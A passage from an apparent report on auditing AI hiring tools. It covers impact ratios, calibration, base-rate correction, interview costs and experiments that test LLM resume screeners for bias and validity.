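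The formula gives the right result for both tools in the first example. For tool 1, the base rate is 0.2, precision is 0.8 and the miss rate is 0.2 in each group. The formula gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05, and the tool moves forward 20 of the 400 unqualified applicants, or 5%. For tool 2 in group B, precision is 0.2 and the miss rate is 0.8, so the formula gives 0.25 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.2. This matches the 80 of 400 unqualified applicants that the tool moves forward.

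Chouldechova shows that if two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they can't have both the same false positive rate and the same miss rate. With the accurate scores, precision is 80% in both groups, but the tool rejects 27% of qualified applicants in group A and 50% in group B. A qualified person from group B could reasonably object to those odds, even though every score is accurate. Psychologists who study testing have known about such conflicts for decades, and *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* traces the formal results to 1971.

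An audit standard therefore can't require every kind of equality at once. But a vendor couldn't use these theorems to defend tool 2, because the base rates in that example are equal. Tool 1 meets all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions without predicting perfectly.

### The case for selection-rate ratios

The impact ratio's main advantage is that it requires no outcome data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the audit company Eticas.ai, find New York's choice of the measure understandable for this reason but consider the ratio too limited to show whether a tool is fair (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025).

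Outcome data can also be biased, a problem that Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias. Their example is arrest records, which can overstate one group's share of crime if the police arrest its members more often for the same behavior. Interview results can have a similar problem. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women would do a job well, but interviewers pass 60 of the men and only 40 of the women. A tool that gave each man a 60% chance of passing and each woman a 40% chance would be perfectly calibrated to the interview results. With a cutoff of 50%, it would select all the men and none of the women, so the impact ratio would be zero. A calibration test that used the same interview results would not detect this bias.

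The ratio is also easy to calculate and hard to dismiss. A vendor that must report accuracy can choose a flattering outcome measure or leave out inconvenient cases. The city has fixed the formula and the groups for the impact ratio, so an employer has fewer ways to explain a low number as a technicality. Outsiders can also compare published results because everyone uses the same formula.

A selection-rate ratio doesn't show how large the gap between groups is. Raghavan and Kim contrast an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The ratio is 0.75 for the first and 0.81 for the second, so only the first fails the four-fifths rule, yet its gap is half a percentage point and the second's is 17 points. An employer can also choose a cutoff at which selection rates are similar, even if one group ranks much lower overall and later decisions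 depend on the ranking.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, and Raghavan and Kim both say that a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Courts give more weight to significance tests, and a statistically significant gap in selection rates only means that the employer has to justify its practice.

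A large gap in selection rates is a good reason to demand evidence that a hiring tool is accurate, but the absence of a gap doesn't show that the tool works. There is also a case for caring about selection rates for their own sake. Chouldechova considers equal rates well suited to employment, where law or policy may favor hiring in equal proportion across groups, but not to predicting crime.

### Whether calibration is a test of fairness

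Calibration has a serious weakness as a test of fairness, because scores designed to discriminate can still be calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants. Suppose Black and white applicants from the same zip code default at similar rates, but more Black applicants live in zip codes where defaults are common. If the bank bases its scores on zip code alone and ignores income and credit history, the scores will be calibrated within each group. The bank can then use them to reject nearly all Black applicants, including many who would have repaid. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighborhood.

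A hiring tool could do the same. In the example with accurate scores, 100 people in group B score 80% and 400 score 20%. Suppose the tool doesn't use whatever information separates them and gives all 500 the group's base rate, 32%. The scores are still calibrated, since 32% of these people are qualified. But nobody in group B now reaches the 50% cutoff, so the impact ratio falls to zero. An ordinary bias audit would catch this problem, which a calibration test would miss.

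One response is to check a second property alongside calibration. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) recommends similar discriminative ability, meaning that the scores should separate qualified from unqualified people about equally well in each group. ("Discriminative" here does not refer to discrimination against a group.) Scores can meet this requirement and also be calibrated. A common measure of discriminative ability is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen qualified person scores higher than a randomly chosen unqualified one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 79% in group A, but once everyone in group B has the same score, the AUC there is 50%, no better than a coin toss.

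Requiring exactly equal AUCs across groups would be too strict, because the AUC in group B was only 72% even with the original, accurate scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel expect AUC to differ somewhat between groups in general. But if it dropped from 72% to 50%, an auditor would know that the tool was discarding useful information about group B.

The strongest defense of calibration is a thought experiment by the philosopher Brian Hedden in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the labels and predicts heads for every coin above 0.5. Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms and uses the best possible evidence.

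In one version, room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. The algorithm predicts heads for 12 people in room A and 10 in room B, and these predictions are correct 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. The false positive rates and miss rates also differ. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, the algorithm satisfies only calibration within groups and violates the other ten, including equal selection rates.

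Hedden concludes that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness. An audit therefore can't treat a difference in precision between groups as proof that a tool is miscalibrated or applies a different standard to each group. An auditor who replaced impact ratios with a simple comparison of precision would wrongly fail the coin algorithm.

Hedden says calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and that violating the other criteria may still be evidence of unfairness. The conclusion is also limited to predictions, and an employer can use a fair prediction unfairly.

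The coins are also unusual because their labels contain everything anyone could know in advance. In hiring, it is often unclear whether the tool uses enough information. If the cutoff in Hedden's example were 0.7, the algorithm would select 12 people from room A and nobody from room B, only because of how chance distributed the labels. But if one group of applicants has scores that bunch in the middle, the tool could have too little information about its members, as in the redlining example. A reply to Hedden summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute likewise argues that the coin example doesn't apply to most automated decision systems, and that some of the criteria Hedden rejects might be necessary for widely used systems.

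*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) challenges the main reason for valuing calibration within groups, the idea that a score then means the same thing for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups. Suppose half of the women who score 70% have had career breaks, and that 50% of them are qualified, compared with 90% of the other half. The score is calibrated for women overall, but it is too high for those with career breaks and too low for the others. No imperfect tool can avoid this problem entirely, because one can always define a group made up of the people it gets wrong.

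Hu argues that the same difficulty affects other group statistics that people link to fairness for individuals. Someone therefore has to choose the groups for an audit and justify the choice. Local Law 144, for example, combines sex with race but leaves out age and disability. A calibration test would require the same choice and would have less data for each group, because it also divides applicants by score.

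Others doubt that fairness requires calibration at all. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in hiring without algorithms, people don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias.

Part of this dispute can be set aside because, as Hedden notes, calibration within groups combines two requirements, and only the first bears on fairness. The first is that a given score should correspond to the same share of qualified people in every group. The second is that this share should match the number stated, which is a matter of accuracy. A tool whose scores overstate the share of qualified people equally for every group meets the fairness requirement but fails the accuracy one.

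## How a wrong base rate moves costs onto interviewers

A tool can overstate every group's chances equally if it uses too high a base rate for qualified applicants, an error called prior mismatch. It then passes too many unqualified people, and interviewers have to spend time identifying them.

### The same screener in different pools

Suppose a screener passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, where "qualified" again means they would pass the interview. The vendor tests it on 1,000 applicants, half of them qualified. It passes 400 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants, so its precision is 80%. An employer then uses it on 1,000 applicants, of whom only 50 are qualified. It passes 40 of those 50 but also 190 of the other 950, so its precision is 17%.

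Bayes' rule gives this screener's precision at any base rate:

precision = (base rate × 0.8) / [base rate × 0.8 + (1 − base rate) × 0.2]

The top of the fraction is the share of all applicants who are qualified and pass. The bottom is the share who pass, qualified or not. For a pool of 1,000 applicants, the results are:

| Base rate | Qualified people who pass | Unqualified people who pass | Precision | Interviews per qualified candidate |
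|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% | 3.25 |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% | 5.75 |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% | 25.75 |

The screener classifies 80% of applicants correctly in every row. A vendor could truthfully advertise 80% accuracy to an employer whose interviewers will reject about five of every six people they meet. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, warn about the same problem in medicine, where developers often train prediction tools on samples with more sick people than a clinic sees. They say accuracy generally can't be meaningfully compared between samples with different base rates.

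An impact ratio doesn't help either. If the employer's pool has 500 men and 500 women, with 25 qualified people in each group, the screener passes 115 men and 115 women, so the ratio is 1.0, as it was in the vendor's test.

The base rate can also fall after the employer installs the tool. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and 60 are qualified. The screener passes 48 qualified and 48 unqualified applicants. Then applications triple, close to the rise that Stanford HAI reports for entry-level jobs. In the worst case, all 600 additional applicants are unqualified, and the screener passes 120 of them. The interviewers now hold 216 interviews instead of 96 to find the same 48 qualified candidates.

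### Correcting scores for a new base rate

If the tool gives probabilities, correcting them for a wrong base rate is simple. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, explains the correction with the example of a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A model trained on this sample gives probabilities that are right only where half the patients are sick.

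The correction uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The prior odds are the base rate written as odds.

corrected odds = odds of the score × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

In the example, a score of 0.80 has odds of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. The old prior odds are 1, because half the vendor's applicants were qualified, and the new prior odds are 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19. The corrected odds are 4/19, which is a probability of 4/23, or 0.17. This matches the 40 qualified people among the 230 the screener passes. The same calculation turns a score of 0.20 into 0.013, which matches the 10 qualified people among the 770 it rejects.

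The correction keeps applicants in the same order, so it can't change a scoring rate under Local Law 144, but it does change who passes a fixed cutoff. If a model is trained on a balanced sample and the real base rate is 5%, an uncorrected cutoff of 0.5, the one pymetrics recommended for its own scores, passes everyone with more than a 5% chance of being qualified. To pass only those with at least an even chance, the employer would have to raise the cutoff to 0.95.

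An employer often doesn't know its base rate before the interviews. Saerens and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it from the tool's output alone. The older method requires the pass rates for qualified and unqualified people from an earlier test. In the 5% pool, the screener passes 23% of applicants, so:

0.23 = 0.8 × base rate + 0.2 × (1 − base rate)

The solution is a base rate of 5%. A bias audit already reports the overall pass rate on the left, but the rule doesn't require the separate pass rates for qualified and unqualified people on the right. Small errors in those two rates also change the estimated base rate a lot. If the screener passed 23% of unqualified people instead of 20%, an overall pass rate of 23% would mean that nobody in the pool was qualified.

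Saerens and colleagues propose a different method, which starts from the training sample's base rate. They correct every score, average the corrected scores to get a new estimate of the base rate, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. In the example, the estimate goes from 50% to 34% to 24% and settles at 5%.

They tested both methods on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers from two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the new cases, their method estimated its share at 14.7% on average, and the older method at 18.1%. Correcting the scores with their estimate raised the share of correct classifications from 90.1% to 93.6%, almost as good as the 94.0% they got using the true base rate. Both estimates were too close to the training sample's 50%. An employer whose estimate had the same error would still expect too many qualified candidates, though far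 fewer than with no correction.

An employer could use a statistical test from the same paper to check whether its base rate has changed. The test detected the change in all ten runs at each new base rate, including 40% and 60%, and gave no false alarms in the ten runs where the rate was still 50%. It would probably be less reliable with real applicants, whose data are unlikely to be so regular.

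### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the proportions of qualified and unqualified applicants can differ between the two pools, but that each group looks the same in both. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) presents a newer way to estimate the base rate that relies on the same assumption.

The assumption would fail if, for example, unqualified applicants began using AI to tailor their resumes to the job description. Suppose the screener now passes 40% of unqualified applicants instead of 20%. In the pool with 50 qualified applicants, it passes 40 qualified and 380 unqualified people. Precision is under 10%, but the corrected score is still 17%.

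Sometimes the original scores are right and the correction makes them worse. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes a change in the base rate alone from covariate shift. In covariate shift, the mix of applications changes, but an application with given features is still as likely to come from a qualified person. Suppose half of the applicants in the old pool scored 80% and half scored 20%, and both scores were accurate. A new advertisement attracts many inexperienced people, so only 5% of the new pool score 80%. The base rate falls from 50% to 23%, and the correction lowers the score of 80% to 54%, even though 80% of those applicants would still pass the interview.

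Flores and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of causation. The correction suits cases in which the outcome produces the evidence, as a disease produces symptoms. In hiring, causation can run either way. A programmer's skill produces good code in a work sample, but a training course listed on a resume may be the reason the applicant has the skill. An employer therefore can't assume one direction or the other.

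The employer may also change its own standards. If interviewers become stricter, the same application is less likely to succeed, but the tool's output stays the same. Neither method of estimating the base rate from that output would detect the change. The employer would have to compare the tool's scores with recent interview results.

LLM screeners pose a more basic problem because they usually have no old base rate to put into the formula. The same score can also correspond to different decisions in different models, as Roy and colleagues found. Before correcting such a score, an employer would have to use its own applicants' results to find out what probability the score corresponds to.

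Models can also differ widely in how strict they are with the same applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using the same prompt, profiles and entry-level job postings for each. In the comparison of Black and white applicants, GPT-oss-120b passed 13% of the profiles and GPT-3.5-turbo passed 91%. But every model's impact ratio by race was about 0.93 or higher, so all of them would have met the four-fifths rule.

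The study didn't measure who was qualified, so its results don't show which model was closest to the right pass rate. But the choice of model could matter a lot to interviewers. If 5% of a pool is qualified, a tool that passes 91% of applicants can have a precision of at most 5.5%, however well it ranks them, while one that passes 13% could reach 38%. An employer also can't rely on looking up a model's usual pass rate, because the rate can vary even within one study. GPT-oss-120b passed 45% of the profiles in the same study's comparison of men and women.

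### Base rates in personnel testing

Personnel psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1939, when H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables to help employers decide whether a test was worth using. An employer needed three numbers: the test's correlation with job success, the share of applicants it planned to hire, and the base rate, which is the share of hires who would succeed if it didn't use the test. The tables then gave the share of hires who would succeed if it did.

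Suppose the correlation between applicants' scores and their job performance is 0.5, and the employer hires the top-scoring half. Under Taylor and Russell's assumptions, 67% of the people hired succeed if the base rate is 50%, but only 17% succeed if it is 10%. With a base rate of 10%, hiring only the top tenth raises the success rate to about 32%.

Meehl and Rosen (1955) applied similar reasoning to clinical psychology in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, arguing that an efficient test must allow more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. The screener in the example fails this standard in the 5% pool. It classifies 80% of the applicants correctly, but an employer that rejected everyone would be correct for 95%.

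According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had also noticed that their colleagues tended to mistake the chance that a person with a condition shows a sign for the chance that a person with the sign has the condition. A recruiter could similarly confuse the share of qualified applicants who pass the screener with the share of passing applicants who are qualified. Both shares are 80% in the vendor's test, so the confusion does no harm there, but in the 5% pool the first is still 80% and the second is only 17%.

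### When an interview is worth its cost

Meehl and Rosen's standard counts every mistake equally. Rejecting everybody therefore scores well when it makes few mistakes, even though it fills no jobs. But missing a good candidate may hurt an employer much more than holding a wasted interview.

A better cutoff takes both costs into account. Let *p* be an applicant's chance of being qualified, *c* the cost of an interview, and *v* the value to the employer of finding a qualified candidate. An interview always costs *c* and produces *v* with probability *p*, so its average gain is *p·v* − *c*. The employer should hold the interview if:

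p > c / v

Suppose an interview costs $500 in staff time and finding a qualified candidate is worth $2,000. An interview is then worthwhile only if the applicant has more than a 25% chance of being qualified. In the vendor's balanced pool, applicants who pass the screener have an 80% chance and those it rejects have a 20% chance, so the employer should follow the screener's recommendations. In the pool where only 5% of applicants are qualified, even those who pass have only a 17% chance. Interviewing all 230 who pass costs $115,000 and finds 40 qualified candidates worth $80,000, so the employer loses $35,000.

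Flores and colleagues' general formula gives the same cutoff. A false pass costs the employer $500. A false rejection costs $1,500, which is the candidate's $2,000 value minus the $500 cost of the interview. The best cutoff is the cost of a false pass divided by the sum of the two costs, which is 500 / 2,000, or 25%.

A vendor could instead try to adjust for these costs by changing the proportion of unqualified people in the training data. Elkan (2001) works out how large that change should be in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, but argues that it has little effect on the classifiers that some standard training methods produce. Changing the cutoff is more direct, and the employer can do it without rebuilding the model.

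For this decision, a tool only needs to put people on the correct side of the cutoff, as Flores and colleagues point out. Giving a score of 70% to an applicant with a 90% chance wouldn't matter, because the employer should interview them either way. But uncertainty about the base rate widens the range in which the scores need to be accurate. If the base rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, a true chance of 25% could correspond to an uncorrected score anywhere from 86% down to 57%, and the scores would have to be reliable throughout that range.

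The formula also treats each qualified candidate as equally valuable. An employer with one vacancy gains much less from finding a tenth qualified candidate than from the first. It could interview the highest scorers first and stop once it had enough qualified candidates, which might limit the total cost by avoiding some of the 230 interviews. But if the screener only passes or rejects applicants, the employer would still need 5.75 interviews on average to find each qualified person.

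Another option is a second, cheaper test before the interview. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) models an employer that can give each candidate several tests whose errors are independent. Suppose the 230 people take a second test as accurate as the screener. Then 32 qualified and 38 unqualified people pass, so precision rises to 46%. The employer loses eight more qualified candidates, but it now spends $35,000 on interviews to find candidates worth $64,000. It makes a net gain if the test costs less than $29,000 in total.

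When tests can be added one at a time, Cohen and colleagues recommend testing a candidate until their chance of being qualified either reaches the level needed for hiring or falls below the base rate, when a new applicant is more likely to be qualified. In the 5% pool, a candidate would have to pass three such tests in a row to have a 77% chance of being qualified, slightly lower than the chance after a single pass in the balanced pool. This calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent. A second language model reading the same resume may repeat many of the first one's mistakes, so a short work sample would probably add more information.

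### Who pays for each error

The 190 false passes in the 5% pool take up the time of interviewers, who are often managers and specialists with other work to do. The employer pays for that time through their salaries, but the recruiting department that chose the screener may notice only that the tool reduced 1,000 applications to 230. The vendor typically collects its fee regardless of how many false passes there are. The unqualified candidates also lose time preparing for and attending interviews they are going to fail.

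The ten falsely rejected applicants lose a chance at the job, and the employer loses good candidates, probably without either side discovering the mistake.

This difference can make an employer too strict as well as too lenient. If interviewers complain about meeting a series of unsuitable people, the recruiters may raise the cutoff, but nobody complains about a good candidate the company never met. If interviewers have little say, the recruiters may prefer a low cutoff, which protects them from being accused of missing someone. An employer that tracked only complaints wouldn't know which of these errors was doing more harm.

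### How the four-fifths rule can reward leniency

The four-fifths rule gives employers another reason to lower the cutoff. Suppose two groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, but one group's average is half a standard deviation higher. The table shows what happens when an employer applies three cutoffs to 500 applicants from each group.

| Pass rate, higher-scoring group | Pass rate, lower-scoring group | Impact ratio | Total interviews |
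|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.37 | 69 |
| 60% | 40.3% | 0.67 | 501 |
| 90% | 78.3% | 0.87 | 841 |

The applicants and their scores are the same in each row. The employer can satisfy the four-fifths rule just by lowering the cutoff until about 81% of the higher-scoring group pass. *Decision Aids for Addressing the Validity-Adverse Impact Trade-Off* tabulates this effect for a range of group differences and pass rates, and builds on tables that personnel psychologists published in 1994 and 2001.

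The better ratio means more work for the interviewers. If 50 of the 1,000 applicants are qualified, at the lowest cutoff they will meet about 17 people for each qualified candidate, even if the tool passes all 50.

It also isn't obvious that the employer treats the lower-scoring group more equally by using a more lenient cutoff. At the strictest cutoff, it rejects 90% of the higher-scoring group and 96% of the lower-scoring group. At the most lenient, it rejects 10% and 22%, so people in the lower-scoring group are more than twice as likely to be rejected. With 500 applicants in each group, a significance test would detect a disparity at all three cutoffs.

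A real tool's ratio may depend in the same way on how many applicants it passes. In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found selection rates of 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a cutoff that passed only 10% of white applicants would lower the ratio to about 0.77, and the tool would fail the four-fifths rule with the same scores.

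The strength of this incentive depends on the rule. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, although an employer may still want to avoid publishing a low one. For tools that give scores without a pass-or-fail result, New York's scoring rate removes the incentive, despite its other weaknesses, because lowering the employer's cutoff doesn't affect who scores above the median.

### When a looser screen is better

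A high pass rate can be justified. If a first interview is a short phone call that costs $20, and finding a qualified candidate is still worth $2,000, the cost-based cutoff is only 1%. In the 5% pool, even the applicants the screener rejects have a 1.3% chance of being qualified, so the employer should call all 1,000 applicants if it has enough staff.

Leniency also makes sense if the screener is weak. If it passes 55% of qualified applicants and 45% of unqualified ones, and the base rate is 20%, then applicants who pass have a 23% chance of being qualified, compared with 17% for those it rejects. An employer that followed its recommendations would lose 45% of the qualified applicants and raise the share of interviewees who are qualified only from 20% to 23%. If the cost-based cutoff is below 17%, the employer should interview everyone. If it is above 23%, even interviewing those who pass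 isn't worth the cost, and the employer needs a better screener.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) supports a lenient first stage for a similar reason. It models hiring as a rough first selection followed by a more accurate one, such as an interview for everyone who passed. If the first stage passes many people, the second can correct its mistakes, but a strict first stage rejects good candidates before the second can assess them.

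The same model also gives an argument for rules about selection rates. When the first stage passes more than half of the applicants, or only a very small share, requiring equal or nearly equal selection rates at that stage improves the quality of the people finally selected. This result assumes that the employer's estimates are noisier for one group than for the other, and it doesn't account for the interviewers' time.

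To tell whether a lenient cutoff is sensible, an auditor would need to know the base rate, the screener's precision and roughly what an interview costs. Passing 90% of applicants may be a good decision if the next step is a brief phone call, but it probably wastes staff time if the next step is a full day of interviews.

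## Controlled tests of LLM resume screeners

An employer's records rarely show which applicants were best qualified, so many researchers test LLM screeners on resumes they have written or altered. They can change only the name on a resume, or remove a qualification while keeping the job the same. In these experiments, the better models usually recognize the stronger of two resumes, although irrelevant details such as the order of the resumes can change the result. None of the experiments checks whether applicants who score 70% succeed 70% of the time. The nearest evidence comes from other prediction tasks, where LLMs often gave probabilities that were consistently too high or too low.

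### Resumes with a known better candidate

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, the source of the 96% figure for Claude Sonnet 4, holds the job fixed and varies the qualifications. The researchers collected 186 job descriptions and used language models to write resumes that met every required qualification and none of the preferred ones. They made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. When shown a pair of resumes, a model could choose a candidate or decline to choose.

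| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate, three apart | Share of errors that were refusals to choose | Declined to choose between equal candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 90% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 88% | 37% |
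| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 84% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 94% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 35% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 93% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 94% | 96% |

The ranges cover resumes written by Claude and by Gemini, and the last column is for software engineering jobs only.

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns. Llama 3.3 70B did no better when the candidates differed by one qualification, but 94% of its errors were refusals, so it rarely chose the weaker candidate. Llama 3.1 8B chose the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors. A refusal takes up a recruiter's time, while a wrong choice can eliminate a good applicant without anyone noticing.

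The constructed resumes were probably easier to judge than real ones. When the researchers used anonymized resumes from a Reddit forum, the models chose the better candidate an average of 9 percentage points less often. For software engineering jobs, Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 97% to 92% and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 72% to 43%.

To test fairness as well, the equal pairs described the same qualifications in different words and included details that suggested race and sex, such as a name or an award from a professional association for Black women. When the details were explicit, the models wrongly preferred white men in 14% of pairs and candidates from the other groups in 24% on average. When the models had to choose, they generally chose white men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference. When one candidate was better qualified, the models' mistakes favored each group at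 similar rates.

The paper calls its main measure criterion validity, a term the federal guidelines reserve for a correlation with job results. In the experiment, one candidate counts as better only because the resume lists more of what the employer asked for. That such candidates would do the job better is an assumption, though often a reasonable one. The experiment therefore tests fairness and a limited kind of validity, but it can't test calibration, because the models gave no probabilities and the fictional candidates were never interviewed.

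### How the form of the request changes the result

Roy and colleagues built their 210 resumes similarly, with a baseline and 14 variants for each job, but they also varied the form of the request. They ran every resume through each of the four models 20 times. Fifteen experts reviewed the resumes, and their average agreement was 81%, so professionals might dispute some of the intended differences.

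Scores from 0 to 100 reflected changes in qualifications more often than shortlist-or-reject labels did. For example, MiniMax-M3 gave the software engineer's weakened resume a lower score but still shortlisted it. When given a checklist and asked whether the resume contained evidence of each qualification, all four models reliably detected preferred qualifications that the researchers had added. But when the researchers removed required qualifications, MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the removals, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the four, missed 13%.

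When comparing two resumes side by side, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it 58% more often in that position and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often, and both chose it less than half the time when it came first. With four resumes, the strongest was most likely to win if it came last. An employer could reduce this effect by running each comparison in every order, but that would take more calls to the model.

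The four models' score cutoffs ranged from 53 to 73, so their scores aren't comparable. An employer can discover this without any outcome data. Comparability is a weaker requirement than calibration. Even if all four models had shared a cutoff of 60, the applicants who scored 60 might have had a 10% chance of passing the interview or a 90% chance.

The wording and layout of a resume can also affect an LLM's screening decisions. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) varied the wording, structure, polish and text extraction quality of resumes while holding the evidence of competence fixed. They tested open models in six configurations and found that a model's ability to identify stronger candidates was a poor predictor of whether its decisions stayed the same when only the presentation changed. An auditor who tested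 only one version of each resume would miss this instability.

### Changing only the name

Name-swap audits change only the applicant's name, so they test only fairness. In the largest one discussed here, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, fourteen models each judged 24,024 pairs of profiles, with a distinctively white name on one profile and a distinctively Black name on the other.

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favored white applicants. In 953 pairs it passed only the white applicant, and in 443 it passed only the Black one. The difference is 2.1% of all pairs, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that a field experiment found among large US employers. Of the thirteen later models, nine favored Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favored women, by as much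 as 5.8 points.

The paper suggests that developers' efforts to align newer models caused the reversal, but it didn't test this explanation, and only one of the fourteen models dates from 2023. Still, the models differ enough that an audit of a vendor's tool may no longer apply after the vendor switches models. Most of these gaps would also be hard to see in an impact ratio, since every model's ratio by race was well above 0.8.

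Roy and colleagues swapped Indian surnames on resumes and found no significant overall difference in scores between surnames from protected castes and tribes and those from other groups. But scores for individual resumes sometimes differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B gave one IT resume an 85 with either of two surnames, one of them from the protected group. After the researchers removed two qualifications, it gave the resume a 55 with that surname and a 78 with the other. In other examples the surname from the protected group scored higher, so such errors could largely cancel out in a group average.

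Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar pattern in nearly a million resume summaries that four models wrote for hypothetical recruiters. The researchers varied only the candidate's name and asked for three factual sentences and one evaluative sentence. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied slightly with the name, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. No group was consistently worse off. When another language model used the summaries to make hiring judgments, the variation made its decisions less stable. Ordinary fairness audits test for a consistent disadvantage to one group, so they might not detect this instability.

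A tool can also pass a name-swap test because it barely distinguishes between applicants. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight public AI platforms, first by changing the names on three resumes and then by submitting the nameless resumes for the wrong jobs. With the fast version of Grok, adding names from any racial or gender group did not change the average score of the finance resume or the HR resume. But for the HR job, Grok gave both the HR manager's resume and a call-center manager's resume a 92, and a finance manager's resume an 89. The fast version of ChatGPT gave the same three resumes 83, 61 and 24.

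Webster used only a few resumes, and free versions of models that have since been replaced. Grok distinguished between the three resumes when each was submitted for its intended job, so the experiment doesn't show that Grok was useless. It does show how a tool can produce an excellent fairness result without evaluating relevant experience. The name-swap results for the fourteen models don't show whether those models evaluated relevant experience either, because the two profiles in each pair were equally qualified.

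### Tests against real hiring decisions

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* compares Eightfold's Match Score with nine general-purpose LLMs on roughly 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. Its authors work for Eightfold, the vendor in the *Kistler* lawsuit. They tested each model on the same resumes and job descriptions, and against the same outcomes. They counted a candidate as successful if the candidate reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire.

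Match Score reached an AUC of 85%, compared with 74% to 77% for the LLMs. AUC measures how well scores separate successful from unsuccessful candidates. Match Score's lead isn't surprising, since it was trained on hiring data and the LLMs were given no examples. The choice of outcome may also have helped Match Score. If recruiters saw its scores when they decided whom to advance, the scores partly caused the results they were supposed to predict.

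Match Score's lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.96, while the LLMs' lowest ratios ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. These gaps are much larger than those in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, even though Eightfold had removed the names from the resumes. The gaps must therefore come from other information in the applications or from how the models assessed it. The paper treats the low ratios as evidence of bias, though differences in success rates between groups could also contribute.

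The paper describes Match Score as calibrated, but its results don't test this. It measures how well each model ranks candidates and what happens when the cutoff is the median score. GPT-4o's median cutoff passed about 68% of candidates, which can only happen if many of them scored exactly the median. If only candidates above the median passed, those at the median would fail instead, and the impact ratios could change considerably.

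A student project at Stanford, Sood, in *RecruitBench*, uses 1,594 candidates whom recruiters had submitted for 18 jobs at startups. The outcome is whether the employer invited the candidate to an interview. Sood held the model fixed, using GPT-5.2 throughout, and varied the information in the prompt. On 470 test cases, the results were:

| Information given to GPT-5.2 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 62.0% |
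| With similar candidates whom the employer had accepted | 63.0% |
| With a description of the hiring manager's preferences | 66.0% |
| With both | 68.5% |

A keyword-based method reached 54.5%. These figures are lower than Eightfold's partly because recruiters had already removed the obviously unsuitable people, leaving plausible candidates who are harder to rank. The test also uses the employer's decision to interview as its outcome, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 sometimes recognized good candidates whom the employer wrongly rejected.

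In these data, 31% of candidates got an interview overall, but the base rate was 12% for one job and 53% for another on the same platform. If a score of 50% is calibrated for the whole pool, then under the assumptions of the base-rate correction it would mean a 23% chance of an interview at the first job and a 71% chance at the second. A vendor that checked calibration only across all its customers could miss that individual employers were receiving badly misleading scores.

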